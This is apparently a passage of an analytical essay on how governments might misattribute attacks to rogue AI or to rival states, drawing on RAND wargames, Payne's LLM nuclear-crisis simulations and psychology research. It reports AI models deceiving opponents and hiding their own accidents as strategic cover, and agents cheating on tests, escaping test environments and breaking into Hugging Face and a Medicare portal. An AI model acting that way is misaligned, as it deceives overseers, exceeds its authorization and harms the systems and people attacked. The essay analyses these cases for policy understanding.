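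The players did not simply assume a rival state was to blame, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had been given reasons to think of rogue AI. The series was called Day After AGI, after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. RAND's synopsis of the first turn mentions containing AI agents as well as deterring the states under suspicion. The organizers' first consideration in inviting officials was whether their offices dealt with AI policy, and they chose analysts for their familiarity with AI. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. A real cabinet might include nobody who had ever thought about an AI system escaping control.

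RAND also did not measure what the players believed. Notetakers recorded which issues came up, so a group that put the chance of rogue AI at 5% could look the same in the results as one that put it at 50%. No comparison group faced the same attack in a scenario without AI agents, and the organizers made small changes to the scenario between runs. We therefore can't tell whether the players suspected China more than the evidence justified.

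The players' recommendations would not settle this either, because Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks also made players favor more aggressive responses.

The exercise also made the second week easier than it would be in reality, because the players received confirmation that AI agents were responsible and did not have to decide whether to trust it. A real government might first hear of the escape from the rival it already suspected. The players wanted a private channel to Beijing for such a crisis, set up in advance so that the two governments would already have discussed the danger. The channel would help China explain what had happened, but a Chinese government that had ordered the attack could also use it to blame a rogue AI.

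RAND has also run an exercise about an accident, described in another report with the main title *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The exercise ran a scenario called Viral Uplift ten times, with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' main questions included how much AI adds to biological threats, whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups, and what would deter an attacker. The published summary does not include whether the release was deliberate among the key issues. The players may have accepted that it was an accident, or the scenario may have stated this and left them nothing to infer, so the exercise is not evidence that officials readily recognize accidents.

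### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

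On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls its signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. The nuclear options began at 125, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the lowest option that used one was at 450.

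Any action at 125 or above on the ladder had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The program then replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Payne meant these accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure, so they cover most kinds of action that leaders did not order. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more aggressive action.

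Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. According to Payne, the models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the mistake that observers of the 1977 quiz game made.

His examples are less clear than that. After another of Claude's accidents, Gemini complained that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even if every turn carried a 15% risk of an accident, the chance of at least four accidents in five turns would be about 1 in 450. Gemini was therefore wrong about the accident, but almost certainly right that Claude had deliberately gone beyond its stated intent at least once.

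### How often an escalation was an accident

An accidental escalation looked the same to the opponent as a deliberate one of the same size, so the opponent had to judge which it was from the base rate of accidents, the size of the escalation and the other player's record.

The figures for deliberate escalations and accidents are not comparable, because the published actions seem to include the effects of accidents. Claude's actions exceeded its signal 70% of the time when they ended up between 200 and 500 on the ladder, and 60% of the time when they ended up above 500. Some of these apparently deliberate escalations may have been accidents, which happened on only 5% to 15% of nuclear-level turns.

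Payne designed the accidents in these games, yet he wrote one up as a decision. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident turned that into 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as the climax of a long deception. He explains the accident in the same passage, but several of his footnotes still state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war.

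*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds the same problem in Payne's totals of the models' actions. It also points out that accidents could make an action more aggressive but not less, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. An accident could move an action three of the nine steps from the first nuclear option to all-out war.

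Grouping actions by how high they ended up distorts the comparison further. Suppose a model always announces and chooses 175, but accidents push its action above 200 in ten of 100 turns. A table would then show that the model exceeded its signal in 100% of its actions above 200, although it never chose to exceed it.

A fairer comparison uses all of the actions. Payne reports how often each model's action exceeded its signal by 50 points or more. Each model made one forecast per turn, so the approximate number of forecasts is also a rough count of its actions.

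| Model | Actions | Share that exceeded the signal | Number that exceeded the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 17.8% | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 180 | 24.2% | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 9.9% | 28 |

The models' actions therefore exceeded their signals about 105 times. Every accident raised an action by at least 50 points, so the 46 accidents could account for up to 44% of these cases. The true share must be lower, because some accidents happened when the model had already chosen to exceed its signal, and others when it had chosen to do less than it had signaled.

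Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and there could be at most 42 more on the final turns, so the total was probably near 300. If accidents were equally likely whatever the model had intended, and if all 105 cases in which a model went further than announced were at nuclear levels, then accidents alone produced about 35 of them and the models chose the other 70. A model that saw its opponent go further than announced should therefore have considered deliberate escalation about twice as likely as an accident.

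By this estimate, "deliberate" was the best single guess, but a model that was nearly certain of it would have been overconfident. Payne did not ask the models how likely it was that a particular escalation was an accident, so his results cannot show how certain they were.

The chance that an escalation was an accident also depended on the opponent. If each model had about 15 of the accidents, these could explain at most 35% of the cases in which Gemini went beyond what it had announced, 45% of Claude's and 55% of GPT-5.2's. A sudden escalation by GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced or less, was the most likely to be an accident. The size of the jump mattered too. Claude once announced 175 and then acted at 850, six steps higher. An accident could add only three steps, so Claude must have chosen to exceed its signal.

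### What the models had been told

The models may not have had this information. The scenario briefings printed in the paper describe the crisis and its stakes but never mention that accidents can happen. A model would learn this when it had an accident itself, and many never had one. State A, which Payne always made the aggressor, had 34 of the 46 accidents. State B had only 12, so in at least six games A had an accident and B never did.

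The program also described the opponent's acts as deliberate. Each turn, it showed the models a record of what the other side had signalled and what it "chose", and it recorded accidents as choices. If an accident was a large jump to a nuclear action, the program also added it to a longer-lasting list of "significant past deceptions". A model that called an accident deliberate was therefore repeating the program's description.

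A real government could make the same mistake. If B's intelligence service had a file of A's deceptions and added the patrol boat's strike to it before anyone had investigated, even unbiased ministers could conclude that A's president had ordered the strike. The simulation therefore shows how careless records can mislead whoever relies on them, but it is much weaker evidence that the models tend to see accidents as planned.

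At least one remark shows the opposite tendency. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude might be unable to "reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne considers this a mistake because Claude was exceeding its signals on purpose. That would be close to the reverse error, mistaking deliberate escalation for a loss of control. But GPT-5.2 may have been partly right. It made the remark on turn 7 of a game about a rising power, and Claude had already had an accident by turn 5 of a game of that type against GPT-5.2. Payne ran two versions of that scenario, so these may not be the same game.

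Another model was unsure whether its opponent's mismatched signals came from deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". This resembles the "playing it safe" that Jervis described, so it doesn't show how likely the model thought deception was.

RAND's players took part in a series of games about AI and considered rogue AI in every run. Payne's models read about a struggle for territory or survival, saw a list of their rival's deceptions, and wrote about deliberate aggression. The players and the models may simply have followed the hints they were given. To learn how officials or models judge an attack without such hints, researchers would need to give different players different briefings about the same event.

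### Why no model admitted an accident

There is stronger evidence that the models hid their own accidents. They received a private notice when an action had gone wrong and a prompt to consider saying so, but in 46 accidents no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. In the two accidents that caused all-out war, an admission would have come too late to matter.

In their private notes, some models described advantages in staying silent about an accident. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident "provides a 'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini's plan was to use the same impression to hold the territory it had gained. Claude wrote that its accident might serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. But in another game, Claude expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

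The rules encouraged this because the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and gained more the further it outdid its opponent. A side's own accident could therefore move it closer to winning, and an apology would have lost it some of that benefit. Leaders in a real crisis may have more to gain from admitting a mistake, as Kennedy did when he explained Maultsby's flight to Khrushchev.

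If a government always admits its accidents, its silence after an attack suggests that it ordered the attack. No model in Payne's games ever admitted an accident, so a model's silence was not evidence of whether its attack was deliberate.

### When such models advise governments

In *Shall we play a game?*, an article about the study, Payne (2026) dismisses the idea that anyone is about to give a chatbot control of nuclear weapons. He is more concerned about models that help human strategists make decisions. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, said that major powers already use AI in war games, but that how far they use it to support real military decisions is uncertain.

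Suppose A and B both consult such a model after the patrol boat attack. A's adviser recommends saying nothing about the software fault, because B may be more cautious if it thinks A is unpredictable. B's adviser has a log that lists the strike as A's choice, and the adviser reports a 95% chance that A's president gave the order. With the smaller fleet, the evidence supported only 60%. In the earlier example where a mistaken retaliation might start a nuclear war, the threshold for retaliating was five in six, or about 83%. B would therefore have waited at 60%, but it retaliates at 95%.

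An AI adviser could also make one error look like agreement among several experts. If B's defence ministry, foreign ministry and intelligence service all ask the same model, each may bring the cabinet the same mistaken estimate, and ministers might treat the three estimates as independent.

Earlier simulations do not show how well models judge intent. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. The researchers measured escalation and found that all five models were prone to escalate suddenly. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and took little account of differences between opponents. An adviser with this weakness would make much the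 same estimate of intent for a navy whose boats often malfunction as for one whose boats almost never do. Payne's models did distinguish between their rivals, so newer models may not all share the weakness.

The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and examines whether cultural associations in other languages could make models more restrained. If language also affected how models judge intent, A and B could get different answers from the same model about the same strike.

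According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists to verify that a model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Checking how a model judges intent should be easier, because a government could test it on thousands of invented attacks with stated odds, much as researchers could test people. A model that did badly on these tests would be a poor adviser on a real attack. A good score would be less informative, because nobody knows the odds in a real attack and the model would have to estimate them.

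## Whether familiarity with rogue AI would reverse the error

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise considered rogue AI in every run, but the exercise had given them reasons to think of it. In 2026 real governments began to have similar reasons. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the public learned of more such incidents over the following months. Ministers in State B who have read about these incidents might be too quick to believe that State A's patrol boat acted without orders.

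The argument that familiarity would reverse the error starts from the claim that people do not consider an explanation they have never come across. One vivid case of rogue AI would make that explanation familiar, so it would come to mind easily and seem common. Ministers would then blame rogue AI for later, ambiguous attacks, including some that a rival's leaders ordered. There is evidence for each of these claims, though much of it comes from experiments with playing cards, coloured dots and pictures of luggage.

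### Explanations that nobody considers

Jervis's Hypothesis 4 is that a misperception is hardest to correct when people have no concept for what they are facing. He gave the example of China, which in the mid-nineteenth century had a very inaccurate picture of the Western powers and was slow to correct it. Correction is easier when people know the concept but think that nothing real corresponds to it, and easiest when they accept that such things exist but do not believe they are facing one now. The British appeasers of the 1930s knew that there had been Napoleons, but they did not think Hitler was another.

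Bayes' rule gives the same result in an extreme form. Suppose A's navy starts firing on its own boats, and this is 200 times as likely under rogue AI as under an order. A cabinet that had given rogue AI a 2% chance and an order 98% would now give rogue AI about 80%. A cabinet that had never thought of rogue AI gave it no chance, and 200 times zero is still zero. It would have to explain the fighting some other way, perhaps as a mutiny.

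Jervis drew on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949) briefly showed playing cards to students. Some cards were the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. The students needed about 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. At first some students mistook trick cards for normal ones. Once students had correctly identified one trick card, they recognized others much faster.

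This is an improvement in accuracy. The error would reverse only if people started seeing trick cards that were not there. Jervis mentions a similar case, an experiment in which training led people to "recognize" a stimulus that the experimenters had not shown. He also describes a study in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He points out that nobody could say which group saw the pictures accurately, so greater readiness to see something is not in itself an error.

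Most people already knew the idea of rogue AI before 2026, but may have thought of it as fiction. When Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, before anyone at the company knew who was behind it, one reader commented that it was literally the plot of a *Terminator* film. Hypothesis 4 implies that people who knew the idea were easier to persuade than people who had never heard of it. The incidents probably changed how seriously they took the idea more than whether they could think of it.

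### What vivid cases do to estimates

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. They called this availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, remembered on average about 12 of the 19 famous ones and about 8 of the 20 others.

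In another experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 thought most of the five letters were more common in first place.

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book for CIA analysts, applies the idea to intelligence work. It compares a CIA officer who knew Aldrich Ames, a spy for Moscow, with one who had never known a traitor. The first would probably think betrayal more likely, although knowing one traitor is very little evidence of how common traitors are. Heuer thought analysts might be less prone to this than policymakers, who have less time to review the evidence. In B, the ministers might therefore overreact to the news about rogue AI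 more than the analysts who brief them.

Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Heuer wrote that describing a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely, and that analysts who study an improbable possibility usually come to take it somewhat more seriously. A cabinet might therefore raise its estimate of how likely rogue AI is after taking part in an exercise about it, even though the actual risk had not changed.

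Detail also misleads people because it makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a rogue attack requires A's fleet software to form its own plan, hide the plan from its operators, get past the controls on firing and coordinate several boats. If each step has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 24%. Heuer observed that people tend to average such figures, which here would give 70%. The same mistake could make an elaborate theory about the president's motives seem more likely than it is.

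Jervis wrote that for at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was planning further aggression, when his main aim was to keep what Germany had. He reversed a maxim of the philosopher George Santayana: "Those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." He noted that Hitler's career made statesmen quicker to see a later state as an aggressor, although it did not change the probability that the state was one.

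Jervis expected a past event to have more influence if it was recent, had serious consequences, or had involved the decision-maker personally. He also thought people were more likely to apply an analogy if critics had once told them they were wrong. Anthony Eden resigned from the British government in 1938 over its foreign policy and later seemed vindicated. Jervis thought this probably made Eden more inclined to see other opponents, such as Egypt's president Nasser, as Hitlers. Similarly, a minister in B who had warned about rogue AI for years, and was ridiculed until 2026, might be the first to blame it for the actions of A's patrol boats.

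The incidents of 2026 meet some of these conditions. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Two days later, researchers told Fortune (2026) about incidents they attributed to a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

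However, none of these incidents seems to have killed anyone, and most came to light a few at a time. Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that people can more easily keep their beliefs when contradictory facts arrive gradually, since they can dismiss each one as unimportant or treat it as an exception. A year of small admissions might change ministers' minds less than one disaster would.

Surveys do not show how far opinion has moved. A YouGov poll in June 2025 found that 43% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Both surveys came before the incidents, and neither asked how people would explain a particular attack. Someone who fears that AI will eventually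 end humanity might still be certain that A's president ordered a recent strike.

### Rare targets and widening categories

If B's analysts have hardly ever seen an attack by rogue AI, they may miss one when it comes. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The rarer the tools were, the more often people missed them:

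| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

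Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. They could tell the targets, which were tools, from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but they were less willing to say they had seen one. When targets become common, people therefore miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms. If analysts behave the same way, a run of rogue AI incidents would lead them to blame fewer innocent rivals and excuse more guilty ones, but they would be no better at telling the two apart.

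Experiments by David Levari and colleagues (2018) complicate this. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rarer, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to be consistent, did not eliminate it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about what they called blue.

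In the luggage studies, people became less willing to report a target when it was rare, while in Levari's dot studies they became more willing. Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. The people searching luggage learned after each picture whether they had been right, while those judging dots never did. Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and others (2021) varied feedback within one set of experiments. When targets were rare, people who got feedback became less willing to report them, and those who got none became more willing.

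Governments seldom learn whether a rival really ordered an attack, so they are closer to the people judging dots. If so, frequent rogue AI incidents might make B's analysts stricter, so that they no longer counted a single strange strike as rogue. If engineers later made such incidents rare, analysts might start to count minor software faults as rogue AI. A long peace could likewise broaden the category of ordered attacks. With few real ones for comparison, B might begin to see orders behind stray drones and navigation errors, as Hypothesis 9 predicts.

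But OpenAI did eventually tell Hugging Face and Australia what had happened. That is a kind of feedback, and governments that read about those cases may have learned from them, so the experiments do not clearly predict a swing in either direction. The participants in the experiments also made hundreds of quick judgments about simple images, whereas a cabinet may face one ambiguous attack in a decade and argue about it for days.

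### How Hugging Face judged its intruder

Hugging Face had to interpret the July attack before OpenAI explained it. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face described the campaign as the work of an autonomous agent system and also referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary". It did not know which AI model the agents used and named two possibilities, a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules and a freely available model without such rules. Both possibilities suggest that a person had chosen the model in order to attack. Hugging Face did not raise the possibility that a respected company had lost control of a test.

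NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* summarized this differently, saying that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent "acting on its own". The phrase is ambiguous, because an agent can break into a company without a person directing each step and still be following someone's instructions. Hugging Face had recognized that the agent worked without constant human direction, but does not seem to have concluded that nobody wanted the attack. It had interpreted an ambiguous event in terms of what its industry expected, which was criminals and spies using AI agents.

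At least one clue suggested that this was wrong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. OpenAI later explained that its models had been looking for answers to a test. The browsing was strong evidence against a thief but much weaker evidence against a government, since a spy might want cybersecurity data too.

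Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's explanation almost at once. On the day it came out, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Yet the two companies' accounts of how the models got in differed materially, and a cabinet that distrusted a rival could easily have taken such a discrepancy as proof of a cover story. Hugging Face was working with OpenAI to investigate the attack and had been given special access to OpenAI's models, so it had better information than an enemy would have had and more reason to be forgiving.

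The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some outside experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. People can believe that nobody ordered or intended the attack and still think that "the AI went rogue" is a way of avoiding blame for careless testing.

### The Medicare breach

An Australian case also involved a government but was a weaker test of its judgment. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard about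 the incident nine days later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach widely known in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said that an AI agent had "infiltrated" a government website (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken far too long to tell the government. He also criticized OpenAI's control of its agent, but did not accuse the company of ordering the breach.

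However, Australian officials seem to have learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, from an email in which OpenAI explained that a model was responsible, so they did not have to work out what the breach meant. The case shows that a government can accept such an explanation from a company based in an allied country. If the officials had found the intruder themselves in June, they might have suspected a foreign intelligence service. We also don't know how they would have reacted if the email had come from a Chinese company.

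Some researchers thought the government had gone too far in calling the incident a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an entrance that required no password, so the agent may only have followed the site's directions. If so, ministers had mistaken ordinary web browsing for rogue AI. But documents parliament published in November weaken this interpretation. OpenAI said in its email that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a test file on it. The agency's security staff then confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

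Even so, "rogue AI" is a loose description of the case. The agent was researching medical spending, as instructed, but by means nobody had approved. The models that attacked Hugging Face were likewise trying to do well on a test. If ministers hear "rogue AI" used both for these cases and for a machine with its own plans for conquest, they may believe they have seen many examples of the second kind, which has not yet occurred.

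### Intrusions that somebody did order

Ministers also know of AI-run attacks that people did order. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence.

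If Anthropic was right, a victim can't conclude that nobody ordered an attack just because an AI agent did nearly all the work. The victims of this campaign and Hugging Face would have seen much the same thing, many rapid actions with no obvious person behind them. Suppose AI agents do most of the work in 80% of intrusions that governments order and in all of those by rogue AI. Signs of an agent at work would then be only 1.25 times as likely in an intrusion by rogue AI as in one ordered by a government. The same signs would have been much stronger evidence of rogue AI when states rarely used such agents.

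Anthropic could judge intent better than the victims because it could see what people had asked its model to do. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* describes a case in which OpenAI had a similar advantage. A ChatGPT account tied to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, in October 2025. The model refused, but later edited a report on the operation. The covert influence operation involved hundreds of human operators with some help from AI, and the requests left little doubt that people had planned it.

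In the patrol boat case, A holds the corresponding records. A could show B the instructions it gave the fleet, but B would have to trust that they were complete. These campaigns also give B's ministers a second vivid idea, a hostile state that attacks through AI agents and denies it. An ambiguous attack could bring either idea to mind. Jervis thought that decision-makers who know of several possibilities may be less likely to settle on one analogy too early, so knowing both ideas might do ministers less harm than knowing only one.

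### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it. The American account of the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing was similar. Palantir, which makes the targeting system US forces used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

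Iranian officials presented the strike as a crime. *'Gravest war crime'* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, reports that Iran's UN ambassador demanded that the United States be held fully accountable for the deaths of 168 civilians, most of them children. In PressTV's *Minab school massacre exemplifies US-Israeli crimes against Iranians* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesman called it just one of many atrocities. We would expect a government that forces separate events into one pattern to place the school in a series of crimes, but we would expect the same from a government at war that wants the world's sympathy, whatever its officials believe.

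PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) emphasized that senior American commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was outdated. PressTV thus treated the outdated intelligence, which might have pointed towards a mistake, as further evidence against the United States. "Triple-tap" refers to repeated strikes on the same place. Such strikes suggest that the attackers meant to hit the building, but they don't show whether the attackers knew it was a school or had it listed as a military site.

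The strike is a poor test of Hypothesis 9 because few people doubt that American forces meant to attack that building as part of a campaign their president had ordered. The dispute is about whether they knew who was inside, which Hypothesis 11 covers. The case does show that publicity about AI errors does not necessarily lead an enemy to excuse the harm. In August, long after public discussion of AI's role had begun, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman still called American attacks on civilian sites war crimes, according to PressTV's *Baghaei* (2026), though he may have meant that recklessness is criminal too.

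### What might prevent a swing

B's ministers have beliefs about A as well as about AI. Jervis thought that the more confident people are in a theory, the more it shapes how they interpret evidence. B may have distrusted A for thirty years but worried about rogue AI for only a few months. Parts of B's government also have a duty to be suspicious. The defence ministry would look worse if it excused a real attack than if it suspected an innocent rival.

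A swing in belief may not change what B does. It would matter most in the most dangerous crises, where a mistaken retaliation could do the most harm and B would need to be surer before retaliating. Suppose ministers are 95% sure that A's leaders ordered an attack, and the news lowers that to 70%. With the 17% threshold from the first patrol boat example, B would retaliate at either estimate. With the 83% threshold for a crisis that might turn nuclear, it would retaliate at 95% but hold back at 70%.

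In such a crisis, B's ministers would also have a motive to believe that a rogue AI was responsible. That explanation would let them avoid war without accusing A's president of murder or one of his admirals of mutiny, and A could agree to it without punishing anyone important. Churchill and Truman found it convenient to blame Stalin's colleagues, and a machine may be even easier to blame because it has no supporters in A's government. But Jervis thought that when wishes and expectations conflict, expectations usually have more influence. Ministers who expect the worst of A may be unable to convince themselves that an AI was responsible, however much they want peace.

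As rogue AI becomes more believable, it also becomes a better excuse, so more attackers will use it. Suppose that at first rogue AI causes 2% of attacks and leaders order the rest. A government whose AI has gone rogue says so 90% of the time, and one that ordered the attack falsely blames rogue AI 10% of the time. A victim who hears the claim should think it about 16% likely to be true. Suppose that a few years later rogue AI causes 10% of attacks, but 60% of governments that order an attack blame rogue AI. If governments whose AI has gone rogue still say so 90% of the time, the victim should now think the claim about 14% likely to be true.

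| | Before rogue AI is familiar | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks by rogue AI | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that a government makes the claim if it is true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that it makes the claim if it ordered the attack | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the claim is true when a government makes it | 16% | 14% |

Rogue AI has become five times as common, yet the claim that it caused an attack is slightly less believable than before. A victim would accept too many false claims if it noticed only the rise in real incidents, and would reject too many true ones if it noticed only the false claims. Tusk's warning that Russia would disguise its attacks as accidents suggests that some governments are already wary of such excuses.

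Honest explanations may also come too late. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the attack and told Australia about the Medicare breach after nearly twelve weeks. According to Nolan, OpenAI employees had known about the German wiki incident for weeks before it became public. If A's government took that long to discover and admit that its fleet had gone rogue, B would probably have already decided who was to blame. A late admission would also look like a story A had taken time to invent.

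### When a higher estimate is justified

Ministers would be right to change their estimates somewhat. If AI systems now act without authorization more often than B's cabinet had assumed, the cabinet should raise its base rate for unordered attacks, as it should when A buys 500 more boats. The increase is a bias only if it is larger than the new facts justify.

How much B should suspect rogue AI depends on what share of AI-run attacks nobody ordered. OpenAI found its cases by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose it reviewed two billion runs and found 20 serious intrusions, or one per 100 million runs. If governments ordered 180 AI-run intrusions in the same period, nobody would have ordered 20 of the 200 intrusions, or 10%. Even very reliable systems can cause a substantial share of attacks if people use them often enough and governments order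 few attacks.

These figures are for intrusions into computer systems, and it is hard to say how far they apply to a navy. Some of the models had fewer safeguards than the public versions. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed much of what happened on minor operational mistakes that gave the agents access to the internet, and on tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. A patrol boat may have neither problem, but a navy could also make an operational mistake or give its fleet an impossible task, such as keeping every foreign ship out of a large fishing ground without using force.

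B's cabinet might reasonably raise its estimate of rogue AI in coordinated attacks from 2% to 5%. If it raises the estimate to 30% because ministers keep seeing the subject in the news, most of the increase reflects a new bias. Researchers could look for this bias by asking officials how many cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. The correct number was 19, so if the average answer were 100, availability would be a likely reason. Officials who answered correctly could still overestimate the risk if they counted repeated reports about Hugging Face as separate evidence.

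People can also know exactly how rare attacks by rogue AI are and still overestimate the chance that a particular attack was one. Heuer's chapter gives an example from the Vietnam War in which a pilot identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. The chance that the attacker was Cambodian is only 41%, though many people answer 80%. If B had a forensic test that distinguished attacks by rogue AI from ordered ones with 80% accuracy, and 15% of attacks were by rogue AI, a result pointing to rogue AI would also have only a 41% chance of being right. A minister who ignored the base rate would think the chance was 80% and might excuse an attack that was probably ordered.

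### Friends excused and enemies blamed

The same government might be too quick both to excuse its friends and to blame its enemies. A small study in India suggests how this could happen. Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi (1974) asked 30 Hindu office workers to explain the behaviour of Hindus and Muslims in short stories. The workers tended to attribute good behaviour by other Hindus to character and bad behaviour to circumstances, and did the reverse for Muslims. However, Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward (1985) found that while Malay students in Malaysia favoured their own group in this way, Chinese students did not.

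Ministers could use rogue AI to excuse a friend, but call it a lie when an enemy offers the same explanation. Australia accepted that an American company had not intended the Medicare breach, while Iran treated the American strike on Minab as a crime. But we can't conclude much from this contrast, because the breach exposed statistics while the strike killed children, the two governments had different evidence, and Iran was at war.

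Treating friends and enemies differently can also be sound reasoning. Suppose B's ally has 600 patrol boats of the same design as A's, and they make six mistaken attacks every ten years. The ally's leaders would order an attack on B perhaps once in twenty years, so about 92% of attacks by the ally's boats would be unordered. For A's 600 boats, with nine ordered attacks every ten years, the figure was 40%. If an unbiased B knew only which country's boat had fired, it should excuse its ally and suspect A.

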